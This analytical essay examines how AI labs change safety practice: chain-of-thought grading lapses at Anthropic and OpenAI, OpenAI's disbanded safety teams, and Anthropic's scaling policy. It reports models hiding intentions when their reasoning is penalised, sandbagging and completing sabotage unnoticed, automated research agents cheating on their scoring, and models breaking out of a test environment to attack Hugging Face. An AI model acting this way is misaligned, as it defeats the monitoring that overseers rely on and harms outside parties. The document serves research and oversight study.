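Google DeepMind's team had spent about a year on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before it compared them with a baseline. The SAEs did worse, and the team then cut back its work on them. Because the team had worked with SAEs for so long, lack of practice doesn't explain the result.

The negative results changed what the team worked on. It is less certain that the team had enough evidence to justify the change, since its own results came from one task and one family of models. The outside studies make it unlikely that those results were just bad luck. The team may still have given up too early because of bad first results (the hot stove effect), but by publishing more SAEs it made it easier for others to correct such a mistake.

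Two labs with nearly the same evidence at first made different choices, so the published studies alone can't have determined the decision. The labs later converged, after new kinds of evidence had appeared at both, including models that recognized when they were being tested.

The timing makes evidence a more likely explanation for the retreat than the alternatives. The team announced the change in March 2025 alongside the experiment, and Nanda and other senior members stayed throughout, so new staff do not explain it. Commercial pressure is harder to rule out, because a probe that protects Gemini is worth more to Google than a theory of its activations. Google DeepMind denies that the team needed to prove itself useful to the company. Outsiders can't check this, but researchers elsewhere with no product to defend had been making similar arguments for years.

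The team also had a standard in mind before it saw the results, though apparently not a numerical one. It predicted that SAE probes would generalize better, and would have counted coming close to the baseline as a success. When the probes fell short, the team began to doubt whether the prediction had been reasonable. People who change a standard after seeing a result usually do so to protect their own method. This team had a respectable argument for discounting the test its method had failed, but it published that argument and still cut back its SAE research.

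## The rule against grading a model's reasoning

OpenAI could reward or penalize its models' chain of thought during reinforcement learning, as it does their answers. Since March 2025 it has advised against doing this strongly, because it wants to read what models write when their reasoning isn't graded. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen some of their models' reasoning, which shows that a lab can fail to follow a rule even when it has good evidence for it.

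### Why labs read the reasoning

Software that monitors only a model's actions may have to find one planted bug in thousands of lines of code. The bug is easier to catch if the model wrote in its reasoning that it planned to plant one. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

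A model's written reasoning is informative because the model needs it for hard problems. A model produces each token in one pass through its network, and each pass has room for only a limited number of steps, so longer reasoning has to go through the written text. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model could handle much longer mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it. The model also did no worse at mathematics when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was not storing useful information in the exact wording.

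Models also leave things out of their written reasoning. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any frontier model describes its reasoning completely and accurately. It claims only that if a topic is missing from the text, the model has probably not reasoned about it at length. This would help researchers detect a complicated plan for sabotage, but would help less with something simple, such as a model doing slightly worse than it could on a safety task. A year earlier, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic called the chain of thought a boon for safety researchers while warning in the title that it is incomplete.

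OpenAI's rule is based on its 2025 paper *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, which found that models penalized for stating bad intentions in their reasoning misbehaved somewhat less, but learned to hide their intentions when they did misbehave. The paper therefore recommends that labs avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought until researchers understand the effects better.

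Following this advice has drawbacks. OpenAI reported that light pressure on a model's reasoning could make it more capable and better aligned. It also acknowledged that ungraded reasoning may be unfit to show to users, so a lab may need a second model to summarize it. RLHF lasted largely because it improved the product, whereas a lab that leaves reasoning ungraded gives up a little performance each time it trains a model. If the rule lasts, that is better evidence that the lab believes in it than RLHF's survival is of belief in RLHF.

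Other labs have been less definite. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, asks developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. That request is much weaker than a ban. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it does not "generally" train models in ways that directly encourage their reasoning to look a particular way.

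Even OpenAI's rule allows training on reasoning text. The company's deliberative alignment method fine-tunes models on written reasoning about safety policies, and Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models early in Mythos Preview's training. In both cases the model learns to imitate reasoning rather than being rewarded for it, but this could still change how it reasons.

### What Anthropic disclosed

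In its April 2026 update, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

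Code that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily grade it. A program that only compares the final answer with the correct one would give the same reward whether or not it could see the reasoning. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which score how good a response seems, and it could have affected their scores. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error changed the reward.

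Anthropic does not know how much the error affected the model's reasoning. One test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a side task to complete without being noticed. On attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic took this as a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes. The comparison can't show whether the error was responsible, because Mythos Preview is much more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the error affected Opus 4.6 too.

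Anthropic had exposed reasoning to graders before. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, lists two other incidents. One affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have happened because Anthropic was unclear about whether to avoid training on the reasoning at all. The two later incidents are plainly failures to carry out a decision, but the company may not have made a decision for Opus 4.

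### What OpenAI disclosed

In the same critique, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. OpenAI then disclosed in May 2026 that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several GPT-5-series models. The graders were language models whose scores for attempts at a task fed into the reward. Redwood had based its praise on how frankly OpenAI's models described their plans to misbehave and on what it had heard about the staff's efforts, neither of which could have revealed a faulty grader.

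OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when a grader has been shown a model's reasoning, and found that this had happened when it ran the system on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that GPT-5.4 Instant was also involved. OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft of its findings and changed the text in response to criticism.

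OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial harm. It first compared the scores graders gave with and without access to the reasoning, and found no clear difference. It then checked whether the models had become harder to monitor over the affected stages of training, using a measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper. The measure is the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. The models' scores on this measure stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on the measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

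OpenAI also graded reasoning on purpose in several experiments to see how much pressure it takes to change what models write. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model did. None of the amounts of training OpenAI tried changed the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded.

### What the tests could have missed

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. It estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. It still worried about effects too small or too narrow for the tests to detect.

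Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gave a lower score only in those. During training, the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without losing it. The graders' average scores would barely change. The monitorability score might not change either, because the rest of the reasoning would be as readable as before.

The affected attempts in this example would be 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 per million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. Frontier training runs are so large that even this small share can be many tokens. If the run used ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood Research's guess, the share would be 150 million. Redwood thought the affected share could involve more reinforcement learning than almost any study of how fast monitorability declines, but the corrected figure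 makes this less certain. OpenAI could settle the question, but it treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret.

The comparison between graders was also too coarse to rule out a small effect. OpenAI compared the effect of seeing the reasoning with the disagreement among graders that could not see it and whose instructions differed slightly. If those graders disagreed 3% of the time, which Redwood considered plausible, nobody would notice another 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning.

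OpenAI's deliberate experiments are the best answer to this, and Redwood found them compelling for the properties they covered. But a model might stop making rare remarks about its goals after much less training than it takes to change its general tone. Redwood tentatively estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had made these models suppress such remarks. OpenAI staff thought the power-seeking example unlikely but could not share their reasons.

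Even if the example were true, reading the reasoning could still stop most serious harm. The model would probably have to reason in writing to carry out a complicated attack, and a monitor could catch that. But the lab would lose an early warning that the model has bad goals, and researchers might then conclude that their alignment methods work better than they do.

How convincing the evidence is depends on how far you trust OpenAI. Redwood Research found the case very reasonable if the missing information supports the company, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure readers. Redwood saw no sign that it had. Redwood hoped to do more such reviews for AI companies, which gave it some reason to be polite, but it criticized both labs so bluntly that this probably made little difference.

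### Keeping a rule after a null result

OpenAI broke its rule against grading a model's reasoning, looked for harm, and found no clear damage, but it does not seem to have relaxed the rule. In September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra still called preserving monitorability a core goal. OpenAI may have kept the rule out of habit.

But the accident was a poor test of the rule. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the reasoning it saw may have had little effect on its scores. A lab that dropped the rule could grade the reasoning in every attempt, about 67 times as many, using graders designed to respond to it. So even a perfect investigation by OpenAI would have justified only the narrower conclusion that a lab need not discard a model after a lapse of this size.

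The damage would also be hard to undo. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview learned partly from transcripts of earlier models, in a chain going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A lab that teaches one model to hide its intentions may therefore pass the habit on to that model's successors. The lab may not notice, because the intentions would no longer appear in the reasoning it would check.

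Whether grading the reasoning is worth the risk can depend on how long the damage would last. In an invented example, grading it for one release improves the model by 1 unit of value but has a 5% chance of ruining the monitoring, which is worth 10 units per release. If the lab can spot the damage and repair it by the next release, the expected loss is 0.5 units, and the experiment is worth trying. If the damage lasts for five releases, the expected loss is 2.5 units, and the lab shouldn't grade the reasoning. The loss isn't strictly permanent, because a lab can often retrain a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Instant, but the lab first has to know that something is wrong.

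OpenAI also stated its rule, and the finding behind it, more than a year before it disclosed the accident. It said the rule should hold until someone found a way to train on reasoning without the drawback. The accident did not reveal such a way. On the public evidence, OpenAI had good reason to keep the rule.

### Why both labs broke it

A lab can make a good choice and still carry it out badly. The three theories are mostly about how labs choose, so they are less useful for explaining why a company that had decided not to grade reasoning later graded the reasoning of several models.

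In what it called wild speculation, Redwood Research guessed that many groups at Anthropic were probably building training tasks in parallel, each with its own scoring code. Any of them could have passed the reasoning to the scorer by mistake, and perhaps nobody was responsible for checking them all. Redwood also guessed that someone could have noticed the fault in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 within a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most such faults before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

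The first figure is believable for a fault as common as the one in Mythos Preview. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a random sample of 100 will include at least one 99.98% of the time. But if the share is 0.01%, the chance falls to about 1%, and the lab would need around 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding one. For rare faults, Redwood suggested an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in an attempt and tests whether the reward changes.

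Outsiders who already know what went wrong will tend to underestimate the work of finding it, though. Anthropic's staff had to look for many possible faults, and a few person-hours on each could add up to a lot. Someone reading the samples would also have to know that exposed reasoning counted as a fault, which may not have been clear to everyone.

The small error that Anthropic reported in Opus 4.6 was a warning, but the larger one in the same model went unnoticed. This looks like the narrow search that Cyert and March described. After one team finds that its scoring code has access to the reasoning, the obvious next step is to check the other teams' code. Anthropic may have tried this and missed the larger error, but either way its process did not catch that error before it reached Mythos Preview.

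Another possible explanation is that Anthropic gave the rule low priority. Its safety case relied little on the chain of thought, so Redwood Research did not take these lapses as typical of Anthropic's safety work. Low priority can't fully explain the lapses, because OpenAI cared a great deal about readable reasoning and made the same kind of mistake. Both labs have large training systems with many parts, and a rule that everyone supports can fail in any part that nobody checks. OpenAI found its lapses only after it wrote software to look for them.

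Repeated lapses without visible harm can also lead to the normalization of deviance. Anthropic's response so far does not fit that pattern well. It called the lapses errors, published them, and wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models." Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether it has since met a higher standard. Redwood expects such mistakes to become more likely as labs hand more of their development work to AI systems, which may not notice the mistakes or may even want them.

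### Other ways to lose readable reasoning

A lab could follow the rule perfectly and still end up with reasoning it can't rely on. Redwood Research warned campaigners and lab staff against concentrating on accidental grading, because other causes might matter more. For example, a model that learns to write polished answers may start to write polished reasoning too, even if nobody rewards the reasoning.

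OpenAI's own results have become less encouraging since March 2026, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign that the model was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, so the danger may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning.

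In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced part of the problem to ordinary progress in model development. Models that predict text better after pretraining can also do more without writing down their reasoning, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers used these abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, and they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Labs can refrain from grading the reasoning with only a modest sacrifice, but they can hardly stop improving their models' text prediction.

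OpenAI has responded by monitoring more. With GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant computing power. It also called for auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both now discussing how to move beyond this kind of monitoring. This is roughly what you would expect from labs that are following the evidence, since they are using the reasoning while it is still informative and looking for something to replace it.

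In December, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) challenged the rule more directly. It describes a training stage that rewards the reasoning, but only for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model isn't learning to get past one. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that hadn't been altered this way.

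These are still test models, and reasoning can predict an answer well without revealing the motive behind it. But OpenAI said in 2025 that it hoped researchers would find this kind of method. If it works on frontier models, a lab that bases its rule on evidence should make an exception for it, and a lab that refused even to try it would seem much more likely to be acting out of habit.

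## OpenAI's safety teams and what became of their methods

The people who had worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind stayed, tested them, and then cut back that work. OpenAI's safety staff have moved around much more. Since 2024, the company has closed three teams that worked on safety or on its mission, and it disputes a report that it closed a fourth. Many of the teams' members left for other organizations, so a method may have stayed at OpenAI, moved with its inventors, or both.

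### Four teams

| Team | Dates | Task | What happened to its staff or work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | Remaining staff moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Advise on how OpenAI and the world should prepare for AGI | Economic research went to the chief economist, the rest to other teams |
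| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promote OpenAI's mission | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | From late 2023, end disputed | Assess catastrophic risks from models | Each risk area has its own leader, who reports to the head of safety |

Of the four teams, only Superalignment set out to invent training methods. AGI Readiness worked on policy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, announced his resignation and the end of the team together. Brundage told colleagues in a farewell message, which the newsletter Obsolete printed, that some of the team's projects would go to Mission Alignment.

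OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced the leader of Mission Alignment a month earlier, on the day the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said she was leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's job as promoting the company's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so its closure reveals little about safety techniques. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls the team the successor to Superalignment, which doesn't fit Platformer's description.

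Preparedness has had several heads. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from the role to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025. A spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams already shared the preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company called this streamlining before its planned stock listing. OpenAI replied on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological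 and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for repeating the report and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its own article.

In both accounts, senior staff take charge of separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. Several teams were sharing the work by April 2025, so the change in 2026 may have been smaller than the word "disbanded" suggests. But OpenAI did not name a new head of preparedness in its reply, although its governance framework gives whoever holds that post a role in changing the policy.

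### The promise of 20% of compute

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made an unusually specific promise to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. It pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on the work during those four years. Compute is the computing power used for training and experiments.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to that share. The team got far less through the company's quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

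One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. If it had promised 20 units spread evenly over four years, the team should have received about four by May 2024. If it planned to provide most of the 20 units in the last year, one or two by then might have been on schedule. OpenAI could also have counted some of the compute that other teams used, because it had promised the 20% to the problem and expected those teams to contribute, although it called this team its "chief basic research bet".

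The refusals are harder to reconcile with the promise. If OpenAI had only been saving most of the compute for later, it would have had little reason to keep turning down small requests from a team so far below its share. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have shared a grievance, but Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote under his own name that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute."

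A source told Kahn that the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas, so if OpenAI later neglected those ideas, it can't have been because they failed a fair test.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

RLHF depends on people recognizing a good answer. The Superalignment team wanted to know what happens when a model understands a task better than its supervisors. No such model existed for most tasks in 2023, so the team studied weak-to-strong generalization, using a small model in place of the human supervisor and examining what a larger model learned from it.

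The experiment has three steps. Researchers train the weak model on a task and have it label new examples, including some it gets wrong. They train the strong model on those labels. Then they compare the result with the same strong model trained on correct labels, which serves as a ceiling. The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70%, then the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copies its teacher, mistakes included, scores 0.

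In December 2023 Collin Burns and his colleagues at OpenAI published results from training GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and its own performance when trained on correct labels. It recovered nearly 80% when the training encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, but only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does. These mixed results gave OpenAI no clear reason either to adopt the method or to drop it.

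Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. He joined Anthropic later that month and said his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI) and automated alignment research. All three had been in OpenAI's 2023 plan, whose stated goal was to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one.

Anthropic published an attempt at such a researcher in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The group included Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, both of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was again to predict which chat answers people would prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR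 of 0.23. The AI agents, which could invent methods and share findings, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favors the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made it easier to fit a method to the test, and some cheated in ways the researchers had to detect.

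The methods' results on other tasks are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The next best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Anthropic tried only one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspected that their way of extracting the model's preferences was at fault.

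More than two years after the first paper, weak-to-strong generalization had moved to another lab without having shown a clear gain on a commercial model. Leike's agenda has survived the move better than this technique. Anthropic now used the technique to test automated researchers, partly because its single objective score made it convenient for that purpose. In a follow-up report, Anthropic had Claude train models directly against problems such as deception and sycophancy.

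OpenAI also kept working on the underlying problem. Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had worked on the 2023 paper, co-wrote OpenAI's 2025 study of reading models' reasoning with Mądry, the former head of Preparedness, and others. They found that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its chain of thought. This is another way for a weak model to supervise a strong one, but the weak model watches for misbehaviour instead of providing the training labels. The study led to OpenAI's rule against grading models' reasoning.

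### Critics and provers

Two papers that Leike co-wrote came out after OpenAI had closed Superalignment. One, from June 2024, describes a critic model that looks for mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. To give the critic known mistakes to train on, contractors inserted bugs into code and described them. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did this less often than the critic did alone.

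OpenAI said then that it was starting to build such critics into the work of people who label data for RLHF. The evidence that a method spread because it was useful is therefore stronger for critics than for any other Superalignment method. OpenAI later added automated code review to Codex, its coding tool. This feature does a similar job but could have come from ordinary product development. Outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI carried out its plan to use critics in labelling.

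Wen and colleagues at Anthropic also tested critics. One of the four methods they tuned by hand trained the strong model to write critiques that help its weak teacher, and it scored no higher than 0.23 on the chat task. That is a poor result, but it comes from two small models and a task unlike finding bugs. It also appeared two years too late to explain anything OpenAI did in 2024.

The other paper, from July 2024, is about prover-verifier games, which aim to make a model's answers easier to check. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Training rewards the prover in some rounds for correct solutions that convince the verifier and in others for wrong solutions that fool it. As training continues, the verifier gets harder to fool, and people find the solutions written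 to be correct easier to check. However, the prover solves fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

That loss of accuracy would be an understandable reason for a product team to reject the method, but whether any team did is a guess. Three of the six authors, Leike, Kirchner and Yuri Burda, had left by late August 2024, according to the list of departures in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). There is no public record of what OpenAI has done with the method since. OpenAI's silence is only weak evidence that it dropped the method, because system cards now include so little about training that they could omit a method in daily use.

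### Debate leaves OpenAI early

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in 2018, but they left and took the method with them before any of these teams existed. In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides which one won, on the theory that it is easier to spot a flaw once an opponent has pointed it out. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them.

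All three inventors of debate had left OpenAI by 2021. Irving went to DeepMind, where research on the method continued. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on language models, with weaker models as judges. Debate worked better than having a single model argue for an answer it had been assigned. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone, but the results were mixed on tasks without that difference in information.

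Irving had by then moved to the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. In 2025 he and others set out how a lab might use debate to argue that an AI research agent would not sabotage its work. The argument depends on several unproven assumptions, including that a model trained to do well in debates is mostly honest. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the lab he had left, were still working with him on the theory of debate that year.

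### Did the methods follow the people?

The garbage can model predicts that what an organization does depends on who is there and which solutions they bring, and much of this history fits. Irving took debate research with him when he left OpenAI, and work on weak-to-strong generalization resumed at Anthropic after Leike and Kirchner joined.

People would also take a method with them if it worked, though, as Amodei and Tom Brown did with RLHF when they moved to Anthropic. It matters more whether the lab they left keeps the method. OpenAI has kept RLHF, and Google DeepMind has kept debate. It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept weak-to-strong generalization or prover-verifier games.

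If OpenAI did let these methods lapse, the reason wasn't a lack of staff who understood them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained in August 2024. He added that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

The compute shortage also looks more like the conflict inside Cyert and March's coalition, with one group losing its strongest advocate, than an accident of who happened to be present. According to Kahn's sources, identifiable managers considered the team's requests and turned them down. Five of those sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another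 source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would also fit this explanation.

### Crises, reorganizations and the stock listing

Superalignment and AGI Readiness both ended as soon as their leaders resigned, which is the clearest evidence that OpenAI's choices depended on who worked there. But the leaders may have resigned because the company had already given their work a low priority, in which case the resignations only revealed an earlier decision. Leike complained of months without enough compute, and Brundage's responsibilities had narrowed over several years.

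Timing is nearly useless for identifying what caused OpenAI's 2026 changes, because there were so many possible causes. In July, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese while Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's stock listing was also approaching, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests." Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* attributes the executive departures mainly to strategy, and cites one unnamed source who saw them as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

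By mid-August, twelve executives had left OpenAI that year, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web. If those exits had been spread randomly over the year's first 33 weeks, more than three-quarters of all four-week periods would have included at least one. A reorganization would therefore probably fall close to a departure even if the two were unrelated.

Dates can be misleading. In an earlier coincidence, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, shortly after Obsolete asked about Candela's departure. A document like that takes longer to write, and the company said Candela had been closely involved in preparing it.

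In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold, and tightened its monitoring and test environments (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Staff must now stop a training run or evaluation if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI said these safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," but admitted that the incident had made them more urgent.

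There is some support for that claim, although a company has an obvious interest in making it. OpenAI had also found that a new model called Astra, which it said played no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already committed to pausing development at that threshold. So at least part of the response followed from a standard OpenAI had set before it saw the result, which counts against the garbage can reading. It also means that someone was still applying the threshold after whatever happened to the Preparedness team in July, although OpenAI has not said who.

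### Did the methods spread because they worked?

OpenAI explains the reorganizations by saying that safety work belongs next to the work on new models. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed but not acted on. Critics reply that a safety team inside the research division has less power to delay a product.

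These arguments are about where in the company people should work. OpenAI has not supported them with a result showing that a particular technique was ready for use, or that another had failed. It came closest to giving a technical reason in May 2024, when Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, responded to Leike's resignation. In Kahn's summary, they described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

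This preference explains what became of the methods better than chance or proven success does. OpenAI announced plans to use critics, which help with code that people need to check now. It built up chain-of-thought monitoring, which catches misbehaviour in current models, and expanded it again after the Hugging Face attack. Weak-to-strong generalization was meant for models that did not yet exist, and its main advocates left. In August 2026, two years after refusing Superalignment extra capacity, OpenAI accepted security controls that add an average of 20% to the compute needed for some parts of training. That figure is not directly comparable with the share of compute pledged to Superalignment, but OpenAI is evidently willing to spend compute on safeguards for models it already has.

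If a product team adopted critics because they worked, it would have compared them with unaided reviewers on its own data and kept using them after their inventors left. If the garbage can model is right, the team would have started or stopped using critics within weeks of someone joining or leaving, with no new result in between. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing when it began using critics in labelling, what it compared them with, and whether it still uses them. Its quarterly compute budgets would show whether work on a method shrank before or only after its advocates resigned.

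Anthropic may provide a further test, since the weak-to-strong idea it tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no measurable difference. If better versions also fail on production models and Leike's team drops the method, the team will have given the evidence more weight than its attachment to the method. If the team continues after several such failures without saying what result would change its mind, the method will have survived more because of the people who brought it than because of the evidence.

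## Anthropic's pause commitment, from adoption to removal

In September 2023, two months after OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to superalignment, Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, the company committed not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low, even if that meant delaying the model. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, but that November it announced that it had delayed training its next model anyway.

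### What Anthropic promised

The policy's if-then commitments tied each capability threshold to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 required stronger protection than ASL-2 against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it expected to know more by the time it needed those levels.

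As late as May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. This was a strong promise because it covered training. A lab that promises only to delay a release can keep building better models in the meantime and use them internally.

Anthropic never expected to reach the highest levels by itself. It hoped that other labs would copy the policy, that crossing a threshold would persuade governments of the danger, and that governments would then help with the hardest safeguards. But the promise did not depend on any of this. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had committed itself "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same."

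### Activating ASL-3 in doubt

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It did not know whether its model had passed the relevant threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Since October 2024, the policy had required Anthropic to show that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the drafting of version 3, recalls that the company could no longer make a good enough case for this, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. A wet-lab trial that Anthropic supported had still not given a clear answer by February 2026.

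The rule put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead, which NASA had failed to do before the *Challenger* launch. It also let Anthropic act without resolving a question that its tests could not answer.

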